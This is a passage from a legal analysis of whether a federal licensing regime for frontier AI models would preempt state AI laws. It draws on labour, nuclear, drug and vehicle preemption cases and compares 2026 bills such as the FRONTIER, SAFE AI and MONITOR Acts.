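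In *Guss* (1957), six justices accepted a result that left an activity with no regulator, even though the federal agency opposed it. The case is therefore an answer to the most natural objection to the broad field, which is that Congress would never leave such a gap.

*Guss* is a less helpful precedent if Congress, rather than an agency, sets the threshold. The NLRB set its own dollar standards, and the federal statute still covered Guss's company. A small model would be in roughly the same position if an AI agency had authority over every model and chose to exempt those below 10^26 FLOP. If Congress instead writes that number into the definition of a covered model, as Senator Romney's bill did, the federal statute never covers the small model, and *Virginia Uranium* is the closer case. The two statutes would impose the same duties on every developer but could leave the states with very different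 powers.

A federal court in California recently applied this distinction. By December 2025, the NLRB had gone nearly eleven months without the three members it needs for a quorum. California's AB 288 let private-sector workers go to a state board when the NLRB lacked a quorum, had lost its independence, or had left a case undecided for too long. In *National Labor Relations Board v. State of California* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked those parts of the law while the case continued, because the NLRB still had authority over the workers and delay did not transfer it to the state. But the court allowed California to protect workers who had lost federal coverage altogether, because conduct outside the NLRB's power is either "governable by the state or it is entirely ungoverned". A federal court permanently blocked a similar New York law on July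 20, 2026, according to Eron and Gruttadaurio (2026), in *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins New York State’s Effort to Replace the NLRB*.

Law (a) would face the same difficulty if the federal AI agency lost its staff or stopped reviewing models. A state could not revive its own rules for a model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP just because the agency was not enforcing the federal ones. For law (b), the California ruling helps the states if a model below the threshold counts as outside the federal statute.

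### How Congress closed the gap

The Senate's labour committee had known about the no-man's-land since at least 1954, when it proposed a bill to let states act on cases that the NLRB declined. The bill did not become law. The California Supreme Court later explained that Congress dealt with the problem after *Guss* by adding section 14(c) to the labour statute in 1959.

Section 14(c), now in the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor*, confirms that the NLRB may decline disputes whose effect on commerce is too small, but requires it to keep taking any case that it would have accepted under its standards of August 1, 1959. Congress also filled the gap by letting state agencies and courts take the disputes that the NLRB declines. The NLRB could therefore lower its dollar standards and take more cases, but it could no longer raise them and send more employers to the states.

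An AI statute could copy both parts. If the agency exempted models below 10^26 FLOP on the chosen date, it could later lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 and supervise more models, but it could not raise the threshold to 10^27 and release developers it already supervised. A second sentence in the statute would let states regulate whatever the agency had exempted.

Supporters of state authority can point out that Congress found the no-man's-land unacceptable and abolished it. Their opponents can reply that this took a new statute, and that a later Congress that omits a provision like section 14(c) knows a no-man's-land may result. This reply is good if the AI agency chooses its own exemptions. It is weaker if Congress sets the threshold itself, because the agency would then have no discretion to decline cases, which is the problem section 14(c) corrected.

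### Free markets as federal policy

Labour law also has a doctrine that closely fits the broad view. Under *Machinists* (1976), neither the NLRB nor a state may regulate conduct that Congress meant to leave to "the free play of economic forces". Union members had refused to work overtime during contract talks, which federal law neither protected nor prohibited. The Court held that Wisconsin could not prohibit the refusal, because Congress had left both sides free to use such pressure. A defender of the broad view would say that Congress had likewise left small developers to the market.

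The U.S. Supreme Court was much less receptive to this kind of argument in *Puerto Rico v. Isla Petroleum* (1988). Congress had imposed petroleum price controls after the 1973 oil embargo, and the president's authority to regulate those prices expired in September 1981. Five years later, Puerto Rico limited wholesalers' profit margins on petroleum products. The oil companies argued that Congress had replaced price controls with a compulsory free market, so Puerto Rico could not regulate prices either.

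No justice accepted this. Justice Scalia agreed that Congress could require a free market, but only by statute. When the companies cited statements in the legislative history that favoured free markets, he replied that "unenacted approvals, beliefs, and desires are not laws". The same objection would apply to a committee report saying that the AI threshold was meant to protect start-ups, unless some provision of the statute could reasonably be read that way.

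*Isla* still leaves room for the broad field, because all federal regulation of petroleum prices had ended in that case. Scalia distinguished *Transcontinental Pipe Line* (1986), a natural gas case. Congress had removed some gas purchases from the federal energy agency's jurisdiction, but the Court still stopped Mississippi from regulating them because the rest of the federal scheme remained comprehensive. *Transcontinental* helps defenders of the broad field more than *Guss* does in one respect, because the states could not regulate the purchases even though the federal agency had no authority over them. Scalia explained that if a comprehensive scheme deliberately leaves part of its field uncontrolled, a court may infer preemption from "inaction joined with action".

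A licence for models above 10^26 FLOP would supply the federal action. But Scalia was describing an uncontrolled part of "the regulated field", so a court would first have to decide that small models belong to that field, which is the point in dispute. In *Transcontinental*, the Court could rely on history. It had held in 1963 that federal gas law barred this kind of state rule, and it was asking whether a partial withdrawal of federal control had changed that. A first AI licensing statute would have no such history. If Congress licensed all models and later exempted those below 10^26 FLOP, *Transcontinental* would be a much stronger precedent.

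In *United States v. Locke* (2000), another tanker case, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to presume that state law survives because shipping had "a history of significant federal presence". That reason applies less to AI training, which has almost no regulatory history of any kind.

### A decision not to act

Even a careful federal decision against a rule may leave states free to adopt one. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat in 1995, and the propeller killed her. Her husband sued the manufacturer, arguing that the motor should have had a propeller guard. The Coast Guard could have required guards but decided not to in 1990, after an advisory committee had studied the question for 18 months. The manufacturer argued that this decision barred the claim.

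In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument. The Coast Guard had found that the accident data did not justify a national requirement and that no single guard suited every boat. It had not found guards unsafe or decided that states should not require them. Justice Stevens wrote that such a decision was "fully consistent with an intent to preserve state regulatory authority" until federal standards arrived. He distinguished *Ray* because the tanker statute required comprehensive federal rules and certification, while the boating statute required neither. The boating statute also contained a savings clause for common-law liability.

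*Sprietsma* suggests that Congress's reason for choosing a threshold could matter. Lawmakers might leave out smaller models because they have seen little evidence that those models can cause a catastrophe. That would resemble the Coast Guard's view of the accident data, and a state that had better evidence, or was unwilling to wait for more, could act. Or lawmakers might conclude that regulating small models would do more harm than good, which is closer to White's account of the tanker limit. A numerical threshold alone doesn't show which reason Congress had. Since *Isla* rules out preemption based on legislative wishes alone, that ambiguity favours the states.

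The decision also helps the plaintiff in law (d), but mainly when the model is small and unlicensed, because that suit looks much like Sprietsma's. If the federal agency had evaluated and licensed the model, the developer could distinguish the case by pointing to that certification, which the Court found missing from the boating statute. A savings clause for damages claims would largely settle the point.

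### Whether Congress could simply forbid state rules

Congress could avoid most of these difficulties by stating in the licensing statute that no state may regulate the development of models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. But this would raise a constitutional question, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures.

*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) concerned a federal statute that prohibited states from authorising sports betting but did not make betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey wanted to legalise sports betting, and the sports leagues defended the prohibition as ordinary preemption. The Supreme Court disagreed and struck it down. Justice Alito explained that a preemption provision must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and must be best read as regulating private actors. The prohibition failed the second requirement because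 it restricted what state legislatures could enact and gave private actors no rights or duties.

A bar on state rules for small models might look similar, since the federal government would impose no duties on their developers either. Under the constitutional rule as Fu and Phillips-Robins strictly state it, Congress may not keep states out of a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that "regulates the conduct of [the] private actors" involved. A licensing statute would regulate large developers, but a company that trained only small models would be outside it. On a strict reading, the bar might therefore be valid for the large developers and invalid for the small ones it was meant to protect.

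Airline deregulation supports a more lenient reading. In 1978 Congress gave up most federal control of fares and routes and barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". The clause is phrased as an order to states, much like the betting law, but Alito treated it as valid in *Murphy* because in substance it gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares, subject only to federal limits. If a right to be left alone counts as regulation of a private actor, Congress could give the developers of small models that right.

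One weakness in the comparison is that airlines remained heavily regulated even when they were free to set fares. They still needed federal permission to fly, and their aircraft had to meet federal safety rules. A small developer would have no AI regulator, although general federal laws on fraud and competition would still apply. The bar on state airline regulation was also narrow. As Bullock points out, states could still regulate airport zoning and airlines' liability for damaged luggage. A bar on state regulation of "model development" could cover much more.

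Alito's reasoning does not seem to require a federal agency to supervise everyone who receives a federal right, so a carefully written bar would probably survive. Section 14(a) of the labour statute is a possible model. It provides that no employer covered by the statute "shall be compelled" to treat supervisors as employees under any national or local law on collective bargaining, which limits states by protecting private employers. An AI bill could similarly provide that no developer of a model below 10^26 FLOP can be required to obtain a licence, publish a disclosure or commission an audit under federal or state law.

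An implied bar would be much harder to defend after *Murphy*. With no express provision to interpret, a court would have to infer from the threshold alone that Congress had given small developers a federal right to be free of state regulation. A cautious Congress could avoid the problem by imposing a light duty on small developers, such as a one-page registration with the federal agency, and expressly barring further state requirements. They would then be regulated private actors on any reading.

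## The view that the field is limited to catastrophic-risk duties on developers

Congress could also define the field by the kind of regulation instead of the kind of model. On this view, a federal regime takes over developers' duties to guard against catastrophes, and states keep all other laws, even for models that need a federal licence. A frontier developer would answer to a federal agency about biological weapons and to its state about electricity, wages, privacy and injured customers.

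The licence would displace law (a), as long as the disclosures concern catastrophic risk. Laws (c) and (d), on children's chatbots and negligence, would still apply to models of every size. Laws (b) and (e) are harder to classify because they impose safety duties on small models. A defender of this view still has to decide whether the field includes catastrophic-risk rules for those models or covers only models above the threshold.

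This view has good support in the nuclear cases, where the Supreme Court has defined the field in roughly this way since 1983. A leading House bill on frontier AI took a similar approach in July 2026.

### Stopping reactors for economic reasons

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Two utilities sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983), even though it held that the federal government occupies the whole field of nuclear safety.

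Justice White, writing for the Court, explained that the Atomic Energy Act let federal regulators decide whether a plant was safe but not whether it was worth building. States had long decided whether their residents needed a new power plant and what it should cost. The federal agency had no authority over those matters, so White found it "almost inconceivable that Congress would have left a regulatory vacuum". He accepted the California legislators' explanation that the waste problem was largely economic, because without permanent disposal, storage space would run out and utilities might face unpredictable costs or have to shut reactors down. A federal licence meant that a company could safely build a plant, but it did not require anyone to build one.

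White set two limits on states. They could not halt construction over fears that reactors were dangerous, and they could not regulate how a company built or ran a plant, even for economic reasons. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, rejected the first limit. He thought Congress had occupied only the narrower subject of how to build and operate plants safely, so a state could refuse nuclear power because it feared an accident.

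For AI, the closest comparison is probably the power supply. If a state stopped approving large data centres until its grid had enough generating capacity, it might block a training run that the federal agency had licensed. But the agency would have decided only that the training was safe enough, so *Pacific Gas* favours the state. A state that capped the compute of each training run to save electricity would have a much weaker case, because it would be regulating how a licensed developer trains its models. If the state banned data centres to stop dangerous models, the ban would fail under White's reasoning but probably survive under Blackmun's.

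### Damages and retaliation

Karen Silkwood worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, where she was monitoring safety for her union when plutonium contaminated her and her apartment. She died in a car crash soon afterwards. Her father sued the company, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages. The company argued that *Pacific Gas* barred the award because punitive damages punish unsafe conduct just as a regulation does.

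In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), five U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected this argument. White, again writing for the Court, noted that Congress had given victims no federal remedy, and he doubted that it would have taken away their state remedies without comment. He relied mainly on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. That Act capped liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, with $60 million from private insurance and $500 million from the government, and the congressional committees assumed in their reports that state law would decide who was liable. White admitted a "tension" between exclusive federal safety regulation and state damages, but concluded that Congress had chosen to tolerate it. A company could still defeat a damages award by showing an irreconcilable conflict with federal law.

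*Silkwood* is the best precedent for the negligence suit in law (d). A licensing statute that fined developers but did not compensate their victims would leave the gap that troubled White. However, AI has no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, so a plaintiff would have to rely more heavily on Congress's silence. *Geier* shows that a damages claim can also fail because it would remove a choice that federal regulators deliberately left open.

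The U.S. Supreme Court's *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990) deals with state laws that affect safety only indirectly. Vera English, a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant, lost her job after reporting safety violations. She sued General Electric for intentionally causing her emotional distress. The company argued that the whole subject belonged to the field of nuclear safety because a federal statute protected nuclear whistleblowers.

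A unanimous Court let English's claim proceed. Blackmun, now writing for all the justices, defined the field partly by a state law's purpose and partly by its effects. A law without a safety purpose is still preempted if it has a "direct and substantial effect" on builders' and operators' decisions about radiological safety. As Heflin summarises the test, either the purpose or the effect is enough. Blackmun used minimum-wage laws as an example of an effect that is too remote. They cost a nuclear plant money that it might otherwise spend on safety, but they are plainly not nuclear regulation. English's claim might push employers to handle complaints differently, but it would affect their safety decisions less directly than the damages the Court had allowed in *Silkwood*.

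Most consumer-protection laws would pass this test. Law (c), which protects children who use chatbots, may force a developer to change its product, but it has little to do with how the developer keeps a model from helping to make a weapon. But suppose a state privacy law forbids companies to keep records of chatbot conversations, and a developer's federally approved safety plan relies on those records to detect people trying to make a pathogen. Although the law's purpose is privacy, it removes one of the developer's main safeguards, so a court applying *English* would probably bar the state from enforcing it against that use of the records.

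### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), as introduced on July 23, 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the clearest attempt to write this view into a statute. LegiScan lists four co-sponsors, two from each party.

The bill requires licences for the organisations that assess the largest developers, but not for training or releasing a model. The Secretary of Commerce can, however, suspend a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order after making a new finding. Congress could attach the same preemption clause to a licence for models.

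The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though regulators could raise that number. It sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Trigger | Main duties |
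|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Publish a report when deploying a model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a federally licensed organisation for continuing assessment |

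Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". An earlier discussion draft would have barred state rules on model development more generally, and LawAI, a legal research institute, had asked for its preemption to be narrowed.

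The section also contains a savings clause for four kinds of state law. States could enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, protect minors from harmful uses of AI, and set rules for their own agencies' use of it. They could also regulate companies and people who deploy or use AI, as long as the rules put no substantive duties on developers about how they develop, train, evaluate or release models.

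Law (a) would be displaced, and the other savings provisions would protect laws (c) and (d). A claim like English's would probably survive too, because retaliation against employees is not one of the three areas.

Surprisingly, section 9 of the bill does not clearly cover a state law that bans a dangerous model without requiring an audit, a disclosure or an incident report. The bill makes the Secretary's emergency order the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but it does not place that limit on state officials. Under White's reasoning in *Pacific Gas*, a state ban of this kind would be inside the federal field. Under section 9, a developer would probably have to argue that the ban conflicts with the Secretary's authority, so the field in the bill may be smaller than the one in the nuclear cases.

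### Whether "frontier" means above the threshold

The headings of the three areas all begin with "Frontier AI", but the text below them refers to "an AI model" and "a developer". The bill defines "frontier model" in section 2 but does not use the term in section 9. A judge could read this as a deliberate choice to cover models of every size. The bill would then displace law (b), the disclosure duty for a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

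The definition of catastrophic risk supports the opposite conclusion. The disclosure and audit provisions apply only to matters related to catastrophic risk, which section 2 defines as a risk from a frontier developer's work on a frontier model. A model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP cannot pose a catastrophic risk in this sense, however dangerous it is. Law (b) would therefore survive, and so would the audit of a small distilled model in law (e), unless the audit also examined the larger model from which the small one was distilled.

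The incident-reporting provision is worded more loosely. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and mentions "catastrophic harm", which the bill does not define. Read literally, the section would let a state demand safety test results for a small model but not a report that someone had stolen its weights. It is hard to see why Congress would want this. Courts can use headings to resolve unclear text, and here the headings are consistent with the definition of catastrophic risk. The better reading is probably that all three areas cover only models that meet the threshold, but the sponsors could settle the matter by writing "frontier model" in each of them.

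### Which developers section 9 protects

Section 9 protects "artificial intelligence developers", a term that includes anyone who builds, designs, codes, produces, trains or owns an AI model, unless they only deploy it. A university laboratory with a small model is therefore an AI developer but not a frontier developer. On a broad reading, section 9 would exempt it from state rules even though the bill imposes no duties on it.

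But the definition only identifies who is protected, and the three areas still determine which state rules they are protected from. If catastrophic risk keeps its defined meaning, the university gains little, because the barred disclosure and audit rules do not concern its models. A developer could object that this reading gives the broad definition almost no effect, and courts usually try to give every provision some effect. The definition would still exclude companies that only deploy models, and it might protect a company that buys a frontier model without having trained one.

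The drafting is also too careless for a court to put much weight on one choice of words. Section 2 numbers its definitions, for example, but other provisions cite them by letter, apparently because the drafters did not update an earlier version. A narrow reading would also avoid the question, raised by *Murphy*, of whether Congress can bar state rules for developers it does not itself regulate.

The sponsors' public statements do not settle the issue. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin praised the bill for sparing smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape" but did not mention state red tape.

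### What counts as a new obligation

The word "new" may matter most in practice, because California, New York and Illinois have already enacted their laws. If "new" duties are those that states create after the federal act, all three laws survive and the act displaces only later ones. If they are duties beyond those in the federal act, the act displaces the existing laws wherever they require more than it does.

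Under Section 9, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law imposing new obligations. The word "enforce" suggests that existing laws are at risk, although a state could also enforce a law it adopted later. The summary from Trahan's office is much clearer and describes the clause as aimed at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte's office promised a uniform national standard, which would be hard to achieve if those laws remained in force. After *Isla Petroleum*, a court might still give such statements little weight.

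Both readings of "new" create problems. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, but the requirement does not begin until 2028. If "new" refers to time and Congress passed the bill in 2027, a court would have to decide whether the Illinois duty dates from its enactment or from when it takes effect. If "new" means additional, a state duty identical to the federal one arguably would not be new, so California could copy the federal reporting rules and enforce them under its own law, perhaps with different penalties.

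The word may come from an earlier proposal. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model bill by the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball (2025), uses almost the same language. It proposed a three-year "learning period" in which states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in certain areas. The phrase suits a temporary pause better than a permanent national standard, because a legislator might reasonably want to freeze state law for three years while leaving existing duties in place. The resemblance does not prove that the House drafters copied Ball, but copying would explain why the word is so awkward in section 9.

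### Two other ways to divide the work

Ball's draft matches preemption to federal duties less closely than the FRONTIER Act does. It would require companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI research over three years to publish safety frameworks, and some chatbot developers to explain how their models should behave. Its preemption clause covers state rules on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mandatory disclosures and mental health, to the extent that they regulate how developers build, test or release models. States could not make developers change a model to prevent discriminatory pricing, for instance, although the draft contains no federal rule on pricing.

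Ball's draft would reverse much of what the catastrophic-risk view predicts for the test laws. It would displace a new state disclosure duty even if the model was small, because its preemption clause has no compute threshold and covers disclosures generally. An audit requirement might survive if it did not also require the developer to disclose anything. The draft leaves negligence claims in place and lists factors for courts to consider in deciding them, including whether anyone had material control over the system that caused the harm. Ball evidently wanted courts to handle much of what a regulator would otherwise do.

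Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*, has a general preemption clause that lists only the laws that would survive. The bill would leave generally applicable laws in place, including the common law and rules for particular industries, even if they address AI.

This clause protects law (d) more explicitly than the FRONTIER Act does, since negligence is common law. It probably does not save the three state frontier laws, which apply only to certain AI developers and so are probably not generally applicable, but it does not displace them either. A court would have to decide from the rest of the bill, which also creates an evaluation programme for advanced AI, whether Congress had preempted those laws by implication. The bill's title refers to eliminating "regulatory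 interstate chaos", which is weak evidence of how much state law Congress meant to remove.

### Relabelling a safety law

The main objection to this view is that states could avoid preemption by giving a different reason for the same law. A legislature that wants to stop a powerful model could cite electricity prices, or call a catastrophic-risk audit a consumer-protection audit. White's opinion in *Pacific Gas* seems to allow this, because he declined to look for California's true motive. He pointed out that legislators vote for the same law for different reasons, and that California could have blocked individual plants on economic grounds anyway. He thought Congress should fix the problem if a state misused its authority. The later dispute over motive in *Virginia Uranium* left courts with no settled approach.

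Vermont tested how far a state could go by passing laws that gave its legislature a say in whether the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant could keep operating. In the Second Circuit's *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013), the plant's owner argued that the state was really concerned about radiation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting the owner, warning that a ruling for Vermont would let any state escape federal law through "magic words". The law-journal article *Vermont Yankee* explains that the trial court had examined the legislative history and found a safety motive behind one of the laws, despite its stated purpose. The appeals court affirmed.

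So courts do sometimes look past a law's stated purpose to the legislature's motive, but that is an unreliable safeguard. Vermont's legislators had discussed safety openly, and another legislature could avoid doing so. A separate opinion in *Entergy v. Shumlin* distinguished laws that impose concrete safety requirements, such as a particular backup generator, from laws that do not intrude on radiological safety in their language or operation. The judge's second group included a decision to refuse to let a plant keep operating after its licence period. That approach would make the outcome depend less on what legislators said, but it would also let states close a plant by wording their laws carefully.

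The effects part of *English* is a better answer because it applies whatever the state's motive. In 2023 New York banned discharges of radioactive material into the Hudson River from the Indian Point plant, which the company Holtec was dismantling. In September 2025 a federal judge held that federal law preempted the ban (Karas 2025, *Order & Opinion*). Stempel, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the judge found the law significantly constrained Holtec's decisions about how to dispose of the material safely. Averbach (2026), in *Why Nuclear Licensees Must Watch 2nd Circ.'s Holtec Review*, noted that the ban applied even to discharges allowed by a federal licence and that an appeal was pending in June 2026.

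By the same reasoning, calling a requirement consumer protection would not let a state make a licensed AI developer replace its safeguards. The test is less useful against a data-centre moratorium, which may stop a training run without changing any decision about how to make the model safe. If Congress wants to prevent states from using such a moratorium against licensed models, it will probably have to say so in the statute.

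A list of regulated functions like the one in section 9 makes some relabelling harder. If Illinois renamed its audit but kept the same tests, a court could compare those tests with the statute without examining motives. A state could instead regulate smaller harms. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures as the state laws, more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. If a state required disclosures about incidents that might injure 20 people, the developer would probably report many of the same test results and could argue that the disclosure still "relates to" catastrophic risk. The state would reply that Congress chose 50 people as the limit and left smaller accidents alone. The bill's casualty threshold would then be open to dispute as well as its compute threshold.

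## The view that a threshold licence leaves stricter state laws in force

Congress could also license frontier models without taking any authority from the states. The federal minimum wage works this way. Every covered employer must pay at least the federal rate, and the Fair Labor Standards Act preserves any higher rate that a state or city sets. On this view, a federal licence for models above 10^26 FLOP would likewise set a minimum, and Congress would not have occupied the field.

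All five test laws would stay in force under this view, including law (a), the disclosure duty for a model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be displaced under each of the other views. The threshold would still determine which developers need a federal licence, but it would matter less because a state could regulate models on either side of it. A state law would be displaced only if it conflicted with the federal one.

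Under *Garcia*, a court must find a field in the federal statute, and a licence alone is poor evidence of one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve every new prescription drug and its label before the drug is sold. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a Vermont jury's award to a musician who lost an arm after an injection of an approved drug. Six justices rejected the manufacturer's argument that federal approval of the label had settled which warnings were necessary, partly because Congress had known about such lawsuits for decades without barring them for prescription drugs. Nuclear licensing does displace state safety rules, but it grew out of a federal monopoly over nuclear material. AI training, by contrast, has been private from the start, and states regulated frontier models before Congress did.

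States can also appeal to their police power, their traditional authority to protect residents' health, safety and welfare, but this helps them only modestly. Bullock's rule of thumb is that the states' case is strongest on such local matters, and the federal case on interstate commerce and national security. A model that helps someone poison a reservoir raises all three concerns. Bullock thinks frontier development is largely interstate commerce and that the federal government should ideally be its main regulator.

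A savings clause would help them much more, because a court can hardly infer that Congress meant to bar stricter state rules when the statute expressly allows them.

### The bills of December 2026

As of early December 2026, three bills before Congress or in draft would not preempt stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

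Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require a company to set and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and sets no binding safety standards. Her July version, with Representative Obernolte, would have barred new state obligations in three areas, but he has not formally joined the revision.

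Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" when its sponsors published an outline in November. Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, said in the same announcement that the bill left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups had similarly urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards, in a letter to the Senate that ARI (2026) published.

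Other proposals combine federal power over model releases with preemption of state law. A Senate draft of September 2026 would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic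 risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

| Proposal | Federal power over release | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developer needs approval first | Preserved |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary can block a release | Preserved |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Government can block dangerous models | Preserved |
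| Senate draft, September 2026 | Government can block unsafe models | Overridden |
| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Government must persuade a court | Some overridden |

Drafters evidently think that a power to block models is compatible with either displacing or preserving state law. Unenacted bills are weak evidence of what a later statute means, but the variation among them makes it harder to argue that such a power alone implies field preemption.

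### Which state laws count as stricter

A clause that preserves only stronger state laws requires someone to decide which laws are stronger. This is easy for minimum wages, because $15 is more than $12, but AI laws have no single scale. Suppose federal law requires a short incident report within 72 hours, while a state requires a much longer one within 15 days. The state's rule is stricter in content but more lenient in timing. A court could compare the two duties item by item, or ask which law protects the public better overall. The simplest solution would be for Congress to preserve every state requirement that a developer can meet while also meeting the federal one.

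Whether state laws stay in force also matters while the federal regime is being built. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues point out, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately. If the bill preserves state laws, California, New York and Illinois can enforce theirs in the meantime. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions to the July FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute welcomed the bill but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements were ready.

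The SAFE AI Act raises a different difficulty for the negligence suit in law (d), because it would make developers liable under federal law for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The victims in *Silkwood* had no federal remedy. If one existed, a developer could argue that Congress meant it to replace state claims. Congress could answer that argument by expressly preserving state damages claims.

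### How courts read express clauses

Three Supreme Court cases govern how a court treats an implied-preemption claim when the statute also has an express preemption clause. The first, *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), arose when a smoker with lung cancer sued several cigarette companies. Federal law prescribed the warning on cigarette packets and limited what states could require. Justice Stevens decided the case on the wording of that limit. He reasoned that when Congress defines how far a statute preempts state law, it implies that matters beyond the definition are not preempted. The Court barred claims that the companies' later advertising should have carried more warnings, but allowed claims for fraud and broken promises.

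Lower courts began to read *Cipollone* as a rule that an express clause excludes implied preemption. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), where victims' families sued the manufacturers of trucks without antilock brakes after two crashes in Georgia. Justice Thomas wrote that *Cipollone* supported that inference but did not make it a rule, so the Court would still look for a conflict. The manufacturers lost anyway because a court had suspended the relevant federal brake standard years earlier, which left no federal requirement for the lawsuits to conflict with.

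The revised FRONTIER Act would put developers in a similar position on many issues. Without binding federal safety standards, a developer would struggle to show that a stricter state standard contradicts a federal one.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the airbag case, the statute also contained a savings clause, which said that complying with a federal safety standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. Justice Breyer, writing for a majority of five, accepted that the clause preserved damages claims in general. But he held that it did not protect a claim that would defeat a particular federal decision, here the regulators' decision to phase in several kinds of restraint. Justice Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority was letting federal regulators' goals displace state law without authority from Congress.

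The Court later narrowed the effect of *Geier*. Federal rules had let manufacturers fit either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in certain rear seats, and a passenger wearing only a lap belt died in a Mazda minivan. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), all the participating justices let the family sue, because regulators had allowed the choice mainly because of cost and preserving it was not an important federal objective. By the same reasoning, a choice that an AI agency leaves to developers might displace state law if the agency considers the choice essential to safety, but not if it allows the choice for convenience.

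A savings clause therefore usually defeats field preemption but still allows conflict preemption. It can also be too narrow to protect the law at issue. In *Locke* (2000), the tanker case, Washington State relied on clauses in a federal oil-spill statute that preserved states' power to impose additional requirements. The Court read the clauses as concerned mainly with liability and cleanup, and struck down several state rules on how tankers operated. A savings clause in an AI bill's section on liability might likewise fail to protect state rules on model training.

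### A release that one state forbids

Suppose Congress enacts an approval regime like the MONITOR Act's, with a clause preserving any state law that gives the public more protection. A developer submits a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the federal agency approves its release. One state has its own test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The model fails that test, so the state forbids the developer from offering it to residents.

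The savings clause rules out field preemption. A developer can also obey both federal and state law by withholding its model from a state with stricter rules, because federal approval permits a release but doesn't require one. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to treat withdrawal from the market as a way of obeying both laws, but in that case federal law barred the manufacturer from changing its drug to satisfy state law. An AI developer could usually modify its model and resubmit it for federal approval.

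The case then depends on whether the ban obstructs a federal purpose, which depends on what the agency decided. If it found only that the model met the minimum federal standard, the state can reasonably ask for more. Suppose instead that the model is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs power stations. The agency approves an immediate nationwide release so that every utility can repair its systems before criminals obtain similar tools, and it records that a delay in one region would endanger the whole grid. The state's ban would undo that decision, so under *Geier* the developer would probably win despite the savings clause.

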